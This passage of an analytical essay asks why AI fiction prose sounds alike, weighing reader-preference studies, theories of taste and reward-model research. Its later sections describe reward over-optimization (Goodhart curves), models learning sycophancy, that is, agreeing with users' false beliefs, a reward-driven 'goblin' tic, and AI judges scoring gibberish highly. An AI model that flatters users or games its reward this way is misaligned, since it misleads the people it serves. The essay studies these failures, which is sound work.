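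That would still support the faithful-learning explanation, and it has an old precedent. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. All of the poems were by people, so AI did not shape the students' taste. But Orwell picked out the comments he found startling, so his account doesn't show how common such reactions were.

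A Czech experiment makes a fairer comparison. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut sixteen published poems at a natural break and compared the poet's next stanza with one written by GPT-4.5. The 126 participants, many of them students, never saw both versions of a stanza. On a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", they liked the AI stanzas more than the poets' (2.0 against 1.4) and thought they made more sense (2.1 against 1.7).

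Half of the poems were nonsense verse, which allows a rough test of Porter and Machery's explanation. The model made modern poetry easier to follow: its stanzas scored 2.49 for making sense, compared with 1.61 for the poets' stanzas. For nonsense verse the scores were nearly equal, at 1.80 for the AI and 1.71 for the poets. The model also added rhyme to poems that had little or none, and it continued a free-verse poem set in a jellyfish museum with a rhyme pattern that Marklová and colleagues compare to clichéd love poetry. Participants guessed who had written each stanza before they rated it, which may have affected the ratings. Their average rating for liking was 2.3 for stanzas they thought were human and 1.0 for those they thought were AI.

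Chen and colleagues found a similar link in Porter and Machery's data, where people rated each poem before guessing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Each extra point they gave a poem for quality raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, whoever had written it. This link is less of a problem in preference training, where raters usually know that a model wrote both responses.

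This taste for AI verse depends on the model. Marklová and colleagues note that people generally rated human poems higher in studies using GPT-2, an early model without preference training. Later models are also much larger, so preference training may not explain the change. General readers also lean towards AI prose, but less strongly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), they chose AI excerpts over expert writers' for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

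### "Delve" and other overused words

Researchers can isolate the effect of vocabulary by changing single words while keeping a text's content roughly fixed, whereas poems differ in too many ways to show what people are reacting to. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had spread rapidly through scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were not unusually common in the scientific, news and Wikipedia text used as a stand-in for training data. Juzek and Ward also did not find the words especially common in any one variety of English. The latter finding counts against a popular theory that models picked up "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria.

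To find out whether raters might still have liked the words, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They more clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made the abstracts worse.

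Juzek and Ward (2025) changed their method for a second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared a small Llama base model with the version Meta had put through instruction and preference training, and listed the words the trained version used more. Then they had the trained version write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve", and paired abstracts that had many of the listed words with abstracts of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they removed careless participants and rushed answers, about half of the ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

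Juzek and Ward overstate the evidence when they call this preference highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, but the figure they report from it tests whether the rate of choosing the wordier vocabulary is above zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. By the same model, the rate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is well within the range of chance. Other features of style may also have accompanied the listed words, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge.

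Even if the preference is real, it is very small next to the change in the model's vocabulary. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the trained one, a roughly eighty-fold increase. The ratio is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice in the whole sample, but the increase is clearly large. A 52.4% preference means odds of 1.1 to 1, which the exact solution for the policy, with β at 0.1, would raise to about 2.6 to 1, far short of eighty-fold. In the pairs where "nuanced" appeared in the wordier abstract, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

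Raters may have liked "nuanced" when Meta collected its preference data and tired of it later, as seems to have happened with "delve". Instruction tuning could also have made the word common before any rater compared two responses. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely, but Zamaraeva and colleagues found that in the small Tülu 3 model, "rather than" was already as common after fine-tuning as at the end of training. Settling the question would require dated preference data and a copy of the model from each stage of training, which Meta has not released for Llama.

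## Do trained readers want something different?

Most people in those experiments had no special training in writing. Trained readers, meaning people with professional or graduate training in writing or criticism, often choose differently. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which both groups judged the same passages.

### Two groups of readers, one set of excerpts

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon picked 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and had people and language models imitate them. Both groups got the same instructions, which consisted of twenty samples of the author's prose, a description of the style, and a summary of a scene the author had written. The people came from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. They earned $75 for an excerpt of up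 to 450 words and had no time limit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old.

Readers then saw two unlabeled excerpts of the same scene, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better written one. In a second task they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The 28 trained readers had written the human imitations, but none judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college graduates in the United States and Britain. The two groups made 10,920 judgments, half of them about quality.

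On quality, the odds ratio for AI text against human text was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers, where anything above 1 favors the AI. The analysis enters each judgment twice, once for each excerpt in the pair, so each ratio is roughly the square of the odds of choosing the AI text and makes the preference look stronger than it was. A ratio of 1.82 means odds of about 1.35 to 1, so general readers chose the AI text about 57% of the time. By the same calculation, trained readers chose it about 27% of the time. On style, trained readers again preferred the human imitations, while general readers showed no clear preference.

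The 57% is close to the result of a much larger and looser test, a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained readers scored 0.41 on quality and general readers 0.08. Two trained readers of the same pair made the same choice roughly three times in four, while two general readers did so about 55% of the time. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but many people may also have been choosing almost at random. The researchers excluded anyone who rushed a comparison or used AI to write the required explanation, which makes carelessness less likely, but even careful readers may have had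 no real preference.

Two features of the design make the gap harder to interpret. Readers had instructions to judge quality by coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the first two favor text that reads easily. Both groups saw these instructions, so the wording could explain the gap only if general readers followed it more literally. The trained readers had also written the human texts in the comparison, so their preference for those texts may partly reflect a taste for the kind of prose that writing programs like theirs teach.

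### General readers liked another style more

In a second part of the experiment, the AI text came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had each trained further on the books of one of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt over the human one for quality.

| Source of the AI excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
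| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |

The trained readers' reversed preference drew the most attention, but the general readers' results matter more for explaining homogenized prose. Their approval rose from an odds ratio of 1.82 for prompted text to 5.42 for author-tuned text. If the models' default style were exactly what general readers like best, moving a model away from that style should have lowered their approval.

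The tuned excerpts were very different from the default. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the tuned ones. In one scene, written in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out to his family and coworkers by email. GPT-4o's prompted version compares his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that follow to an overcooked noodle. The tuned version is profane and full of internet slang, and it runs one imagined disaster into the next.

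There are several reasons to be cautious about the jump from 1.82 to 5.42. Readers compared tuned and prompted excerpts with human text, but never with each other. The lower figure also averages three models, and for GPT-4o alone, the rise among general readers was a modest one, from 62% to 70%. Each tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the result rests on 30 pieces of AI text, and GPT-4o had removed grammatical slips and awkward phrases from them before anyone read them. The published margins of error account for differences between readers but not for the small number of excerpts.

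The two parts also covered different sets of authors, but the researchers compared results for the 30 authors who appeared in both. The AI's success rate on quality was higher with tuning for 24 of the 30, and the median gain was 13.4 percentage points. These figures combine the two groups of readers, and general readers made most of the judgments.

The default style, then, is probably not the one general readers would like most. This counts against a strong version of the faithful-learning explanation, in which models write as they do because nothing would please ordinary people more. It doesn't establish a Goodhart failure, because a model could learn every rater choice correctly and still write prose that its raters would have rejected for something better. If none of the candidates reads like the tuned excerpts, raters can't choose that style, and the reward model learns their preferences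 only among the candidates they saw. Training also rewards only what the policy writes, so a style it almost never produces is unlikely to become more common.

A developer could find out which of these happened by scoring the prompted and tuned excerpts with the reward model. If the prompted excerpts scored higher while general readers still preferred the tuned ones, the reward model would be mispredicting its raters' preferences. If the tuned excerpts scored higher, the reward model would have learned a preference that training failed to carry over into the language model's writing.

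### What each group looks for

Readers in the experiment had to justify each choice in a few sentences, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzes these justifications for the 28 trained readers and 131 general readers. This appears to be the same experiment with a smaller general group, so it doesn't count as a replication. The paper also reports majority votes, which exaggerate any preference. Most trained readers preferred the human text to the prompted models' text in 82.7% of pairs, but trained readers chose the human text in only about 73% of individual judgments. After tuning, majorities of both groups favored the AI text, in 62% of pairs for trained readers and 69% for general readers. That difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it became clear with 516 general readers, who favored the tuned text more than trained readers did.

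General readers tended to praise an excerpt because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Trained readers wrote more, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They paid attention to the narrator's point of view and to what an image contributed, and they marked prose down for explaining too much. The two groups disagreed about the tuned Tulathimutte excerpt. A trained reader admired its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the other excerpt for its simple language.

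These reasons fit the idea that people mistake easy reading for good writing, but people can be wrong about why they chose something, and the instructions had mentioned fluency. A measurement of clichés in the larger experiment gives some independent support. Trained readers were much less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if Pangram had flagged it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't penalize flagged text at all.

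Fluency can sway trained readers too. Some weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them where they had unknowingly preferred AI text. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. This may be hindsight, since the writer had just had an unpleasant surprise. But if a graduate student in fiction can read that way while judging a batch of ten pairs, a contractor with a daily quota surely can.

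In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to infer what readers value from their ratings alone. They combined five existing datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 short texts by people and models, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they took every pair of texts the reader had scored differently and trained a classifier to predict the preferred one from the differences in features. They then profiled the reader by how heavily the classifier relied on each feature. An algorithm sorted these profiles into two groups without any data on which readers were experts.

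The two groups matched readers' expertise fairly well. One consisted mainly of general readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional movement. Creative writing students were in both groups.

General readers in these data often preferred the AI's versions in a collection of film synopses. Those versions had fewer long words than the human ones but longer and more deeply nested sentences, so the readers' preference was not simply for plain prose. The umbrellas opening roughly fits the same description, with elaborate sentences made of easy words.

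Marco and colleagues also report how often readers preferred AI text in four of the datasets, which ranged from 58% among business students to 2% among critics and writers. But the datasets differed in their texts as well as their readers. The business students compared synopses from public film databases with those of a small model trained for the task, while the critics and writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with the output of early chatbots. Some of the difference between the two profiles may therefore come from what people were reading. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon avoided this problem by giving both groups the same excerpts, so their experiment is better evidence that the readers themselves differ. Marco and colleagues add a plausible account of what the readers differ about.

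Both groups relied to a similar degree on how predictable the text was to another language model, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues meant by typicality. But a profile gives only the weight of a feature and not its direction, so this doesn't show that critics like typical prose as much as anyone. Two readers could rely on predictability equally even if one sought it out and the other avoided it. The measure is also a total over the whole text, so it partly reflects length.

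### Whose verdict counts?

If the two groups want different prose, a developer who wants "good writing" has to decide whose choices to count. David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) makes the classic case for deferring to qualified judges.

Hume argued that some tastes are better than others, even though he started from the view that beauty exists in the mind of the person who perceives it. Nobody treats all tastes as equal in extreme cases, and Hume thought that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would rightly be ignored. He also noticed that some works appeal to very different societies. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still did so in the Paris and London of Hume's day. Hume concluded that certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to please people, provided nothing interferes.

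Hume thought that most readers judge poorly most of the time, as a person with a fever misjudges flavors, because of obstacles such as haste, inexperience and prejudice. He therefore took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of the few people who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. To explain delicacy, he borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

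By Hume's criteria, the usual rating task is a poor test of quality because it collects quick verdicts from people with little practice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which about two-thirds of participants didn't know the poet assigned to them. They draw on reception theory, which holds that readers help create a text's meaning and need literary experience to do it well. Readers without that experience, they argue, may reward superficial readability over complexity. Their alternative is a fifteen-question evaluation modeled on how editors accept or reject stories.

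The worry is reasonable, but the argument assumes that complexity is better than readability, which is what the two groups of readers disagree about. Hume's account has a more general form of this problem. Good works are those that good judges approve, and good judges are people who have practiced on good works and compared them. It's hard to see how anyone could pick the judges without already knowing which works are good. Graduate writing programs have a version of this problem too, since established writers choose the students.

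The philosopher Peter Kivy argued in 1967 that Hume can break the circle because we can recognize some of the marks of a good judge without a prior list of good works. Delicacy is the clearest example. A researcher could change one detail in a funeral story, so that the uncle who bought the second-cheapest coffin later boasts of having bought the best, and see which readers notice. This would identify the attentive readers, but it wouldn't show that their preferences are better, just as detecting a little iron in a wine doesn't settle how much it matters.

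Someone who enjoys the umbrellas might reasonably ask why it should matter to them that a qualified judge does not. Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard in a 2002 paper. His answer relies on works that have lasted, such as Homer's. He argues that they offer experiences more worth having than most, and that people who can appreciate them are good guides to other such experiences. On this reading, the expert's verdict is partly a prediction that, with enough practice, the reader would also come to value the other passage more.

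That would bring two possible training targets close together: what raters would prefer after a lot of reading, and quality by an independent standard. Researchers could test this by having general readers judge pairs of excerpts before and after a year of serious reading, and checking whether their choices moved toward those of trained readers. Comparing trained and untrained readers can't answer the question, because people who sign up for a graduate degree in fiction probably had unusual taste to begin with.

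The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a much less flattering account of expert taste in *Distinction* (1979). Using surveys of more than a thousand people in France in the 1960s, he showed that taste in music, painting and much else closely followed education and class. One question asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with little schooling tended to choose a sunset or a first communion, while those with the most schooling were more likely than others to think cabbages or tree bark could make one. The umbrellas are like the subjects the first group chose, and the second-cheapest coffin is like those the second group was more open to.

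Bourdieu argued that educated people learn to distrust easy pleasures, and that this taste helps set them apart. If he is right, trained readers might reject fluent prose because it is easy, and agree with each other because they had similar training. Some of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed partly believed this about themselves. One said their fellow students had all arrived having read the same books. Another thought AI's "homogenizing voice" was no different from the pressure toward sameness in American writing programs.

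The blind judgments count against the simplest version of this account, that trained readers just reward their own kind. They chose author-tuned AI text over their colleagues' writing 58% of the time. The dislike of chatbot prose also isn't limited to American writing programs. In Marco and colleagues' data, critics who compared the novelist Patricio Pron's Spanish synopses with GPT-4's favored the AI only 13% of the time. Bourdieu could fairly reply that critics everywhere get a similar education, and that the tuned models were imitating the acclaimed authors whom writing programs teach students to admire.

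Showing where a taste came from does not show that it is mistaken. People have to learn to taste wine too, and trained tasters can still detect something that is really there. But Bourdieu's account does undermine the argument that experts' closer agreement proves they are perceiving something real. An agreement score of 0.41 is consistent with trained readers seeing quality that others miss, but also with their sharing a set of conventions. So a developer who hires trained readers, or trains a reward model on their edits, gets more consistent judgments and a different style, but still has to defend that style on grounds other than agreement.

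### How much taste is shared?

Even Hume allowed for some innocent disagreement. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody should try to argue them out of it. Both sides in the dispute between trained and general readers tend to speak as if each group had a single taste, so it matters how much of taste is personal in this way.

Psychologists have measured this more carefully for images than for prose. In a 2010 experiment summarized in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin had people choose between pairs of images, some of real-world subjects and some abstract. Each person's preferences were consistent, but people agreed little with each other, though much more about the real-world images than the abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin attribute this difference to people bringing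 similar associations to a recognizable scene, while an abstract pattern means something different to each viewer. The images were not artworks, as *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* points out, so the result may not apply directly to art.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. They divided the variation in taste into shared taste, the tendency of some items to score higher with everyone, and private taste, an individual's liking for particular items apart from what the group thinks of them. Private taste made up 75% of the total for abstract art and 40% for faces. The researchers also told half of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate as other people would, which changed the ratings of the artworks less than those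 of the faces.

Applying this to writing takes some guesswork. A story has recognizable content, so by Vessel and Rubin's reasoning people might largely agree about which events and characters they like. But in the excerpt experiment, both passages in a pair described the same scene, so readers had to choose mainly on style, and taste in style may be more like taste in abstract art. If so, general readers' score of 0.08 could hide thousands of firm, conflicting preferences.

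It could also conceal thousands of choices made without any real preference. Vessel and Rubin could distinguish private tastes from indifference because they checked whether each person's choices were consistent. Nobody has done the same for these excerpts, though it would be cheap to show a few hundred readers the same pairs again a month later. Readers who mostly repeat their choices while disagreeing with one another have private tastes, and those who switch about half the time had no preference worth learning. The trained readers should take the test as well, because even they disagreed about roughly one pair in four.

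## Does optimization push prose past what raters liked?

Even when raters have a firm preference, training can overshoot it. For example, a model might write nine similes because raters liked two. Researchers have shown that language models can overshoot this way on ordinary requests, but the evidence for fiction is mostly indirect.

Researchers have shown that language models can overshoot in this way on ordinary requests. For fiction, the evidence is mostly indirect.

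### Where the true score turns down

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the responses had actually improved.

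The researchers used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. For both methods, the researchers measured the distance from the starting model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence. Keeping the best of 16 responses gives a d of about 1.4, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4.

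The gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

> best-of-n: gold score = d · ( a − b · d )
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

Here a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly further optimization erodes it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The small model's scores keep rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only those would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then checked it with n up to 60,000, so its support doesn't come only from the data used to choose it.

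Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overshoot. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. This could matter for fiction, because a large preference dataset may contain only a few hundred pairs of stories. However, a reward model can presumably apply some of what it learns from other kinds of text to stories.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. If this holds for prose, a stronger penalty would leave a model with fewer stock details, such as umbrellas, but would not otherwise improve its writing. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on their training settings.

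Collecting fresh comparisons looks more promising. Suppose a developer splits the same distance into k rounds and fits a new reward model to new choices before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds b · d · log k to the gold score under reinforcement learning. The same formula puts the peak k times as far out, so with four rounds the policy could move four times as far before its responses got worse. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. But it suggests that developers who keep collecting choices on the newest model's output should overshoot less than the 2022 curves imply.

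These experiments used general instructions rather than requests for stories. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for fiction with human readers' ratings as the true score. Raychev and colleagues came closest with their story-writing policies, but they used an AI judge's ratings instead.

### Can reward models recognize good style?

Researchers can also look for the weakness in the reward model before anyone optimizes against it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, with each pair meant to differ only in style and creativity. Two writing instructors outlined prompts in 51 categories, from poems and eulogies to product manuals, and 20 language models wrote the responses. The researchers discarded responses with serious errors and had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to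 3, where 3 meant publishable creative work and 2 meant competent but predictable. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores were at least a point apart.

They then counted how often various models picked the text that the annotators preferred. A coin toss would get 50%.

| Type of model | Number tested | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
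|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% |
| AI judges without special training | 14 | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

The standard reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7%, and the AI judges averaged 53.9%. The three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, averaged about 65% across both languages. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for them, but that is the score of the best of the three on English texts.

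Ying and colleagues conclude that a reward model may need to reason before it can judge style, but their own results make this doubtful. Two generative models of the same size both reason first, yet one scored 81.8% in English and the other 56.8%. Among the AI judges, those built to reason at length did no better than the rest. Something else about the best model, perhaps its training data, probably explains more of its success than reasoning does.

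The benchmark's pairs are supposed to match in length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words (median about 960) and the rejected ones 840 (median about 790). Many reward models favor length, so this mismatch should have made the test easier for them, and it may have helped the best generative model. One of the four standard models was built to score mathematics, and its English results match another model's to the first decimal place in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out the mathematics model raises the average only to 53.6%, so the main result still holds. But it doesn't hold for every reward model. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% of 1,200 English pairs right, far more than luck would explain.

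The large swings between genres are harder to trust. One reward model scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and another 18.2%, which Ying and colleagues treat as a sign of severe instability. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were apparently only 11 pairs, of which the first model got nine right and the second got two. Random guessing would get at least nine or at most two right about one time in fifteen.

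English scripts for stage and screen are more interesting because the AI judges erred in the same direction. Thirteen of the fourteen agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and three agreed in only 17% of pairs. There were only about 23 pairs, so a few odd scripts could explain this. These judges may also share a taste in dialogue that the annotators don't.

A reward model that is right 53% of the time still scores one text in a pair higher than the other. Some features of the text must raise its score, and they are mostly not the ones that led annotators to call a text creative. A policy trained on these scores will produce more of the features that raise them.

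This probably matters most late in training. Early on, a model's responses to one prompt may differ in grammar, relevance and accuracy, which reward models judge fairly well. Once the model seldom makes mistakes in these areas, its responses differ mainly in style, and the scores contain little information about which is better. The writing would then stop improving while the reward kept rising. It would get worse only if the reward model favored features that readers dislike, and near-chance accuracy on style does not show that it does.

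The low scores also don't show that the reward models failed to learn their own raters' taste. The annotators trained for eight hours with a scoring guide that marks down predictable work, and trained readers often choose differently from general readers. A reward model that had learned general readers' taste perfectly could therefore do badly on this test. Researchers could check this by having general readers judge the same 1,800 pairs. If their choices matched the reward models', the low scores would be evidence of faithful learning. All seven reward models are also public and fairly small, and the leading developers don't publish theirs.

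### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A reward model doesn't have to be wrong for a minor preference to take over a model's prose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a behavior more common. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any feature that a response may have. For a feature that is either present or absent, and with β as the weight on the KL penalty, it comes to

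> change in the feature's share = p · (1 − p) · ( M₁ − M₀ ) / Z

The feature appears in a share p of the starting model's responses. M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, M₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the average over all of them. Training makes the feature more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Under mild optimization, this reduces to whether responses with the feature have a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues then show that, if Bradley–Terry describes the raters correctly, the average reward is higher exactly when the raters' average log-odds favor the feature. A simple majority is not always enough, because a few pairs in which raters strongly reject the feature can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it.

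To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

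The same formula should apply to a stylistic tic, but this is an inference, since Shapira and colleagues ran no tests on style. Suppose 10% of a starting model's funeral openings end with a wise remark about grief, and raters prefer such an opening 55% of the time to one that is otherwise just as good. The difference in reward is only 0.2, but training raises the share to about 45% with β at 0.1 and to 86% with β at 0.05.

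The trained model puts wise remarks in 86% of its openings, a share no rater asked for, but this isn't over-optimization in the Goodhart sense. New raters comparing its openings with the starting model's would still prefer the wise remarks by the same small margin, as the reward predicts. Shapira and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, treating sycophancy more as a feature of people's preferences than as a failure of reward modeling.

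Their theorem also shows how strong optimization can reward a style that raters mostly dislike. Because exp(r/β) grows fast, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every plain opening scores 0, nine in ten ornate openings score −0.5, and the tenth scores 2. The average ornate opening scores lower than a plain one, and training with β = 2 makes ornate openings slightly rarer. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by nearly six, and the policy learns to write the kind that scored 2. Raters may really love that kind, but if the score is the reward model's mistake, the policy has learned to write ornate prose that nobody liked.

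OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a tic that a reward helped spread. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The source was training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored responses with creature words higher than otherwise similar responses without them, which is the kind of gap the theorem requires.

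The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the others did. The habit also spread to other personalities. OpenAI's explanation for the spread is that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

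This is good evidence that a faulty reward can create a stylistic habit in a widely used model, but weaker evidence that the habit went past what people liked. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and that no sudden drop on an evaluation revealed the problem. A rater who saw a single response might have liked the goblin in it.

### Prose that tries too hard

Plenty of AI fiction is flashy rather than bland. The blogger Nostalgebraist described this style in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about DeepSeek's model R1 and an experimental fiction model from OpenAI. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Alexander, 2026) summarizes the essay's argument that the models fill their stories with flashy phrases that impress at first glance. Nostalgebraist calls these "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg. In one example, a woman's shadow comes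 loose and she finds it under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke".

Typicality bias doesn't obviously predict such a sentence, since a base model would assign the umbrellas a far higher probability than the unfinished Tuesdays. Yet flashy prose is also homogenized, in that its style is narrow. Coagulopath, another writer whom Alexander quotes, complains that R1 keeps using the same 20 or 30 images, such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats, and that its style is recognizable after about ten samples. R1 often joins something abstract to something concrete, a formula a writer could follow almost mechanically. Of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, this looks most like the extremal kind, as with the nine similes.

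Alexander thinks preference training pushed a fairly weak model to impress raters who had little training in reading fiction. Such a model would learn a few easy tricks that sound literary until the reader notices, half a second later, that they mean nothing. He compares this with a Kenyan writer's account of pupils memorizing "wow words" to impress examiners in school composition exams. If that account is right, people under pressure to please a hurried marker arrive at a similar style without any reward model.

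The explanation is plausible, but Alexander is guessing about how the two models learned to write, and he has no ratings showing that untrained people liked the results. Ratings could also show whether those people liked whole stories full of eyeball kicks or only an occasional eyeball kick.

There are hints that people do like this kind of prose. GPT-4o's prompted prose could be as flashy as the tarot-card passage, and general readers in the excerpt experiment usually preferred it to the writing students'. Experienced judges can like such writing too. In *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, Michel (2026) discusses a story in the magazine *Granta* that won a prize and was praised for its "lyrical precision". Michel finds it full of nonsensical metaphors and suspects that AI wrote it. The suspicion is unproven, and Michel notes that people write incoherent metaphors too, but human judges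 chose the story either way.

Judges who expect AI prose can be harder to please. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, Branwen writes of the best entries, "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them", and adds that they might be worth rereading after careful editing. Many of the stories were allegories about AI, which none of the judges had expected.

### When the judge is a model

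AI judges may have rewarded flashy prose even if human raters did not. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models rate such prose. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to score each version out of 10 for literary quality. The models gave high scores even to the most extreme versions, which were close to gibberish and included phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

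Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the result held even when the models reasoned before answering. He also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the score a model gave it. After he published an earlier version of the experiment, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI trained the model to recognize them. That would make later tests with the same phrases less informative, but it would not explain why the models still gave nonsense high marks. GPT-5.4 is now several releases old, and no one seems to have published a repeat on current models.

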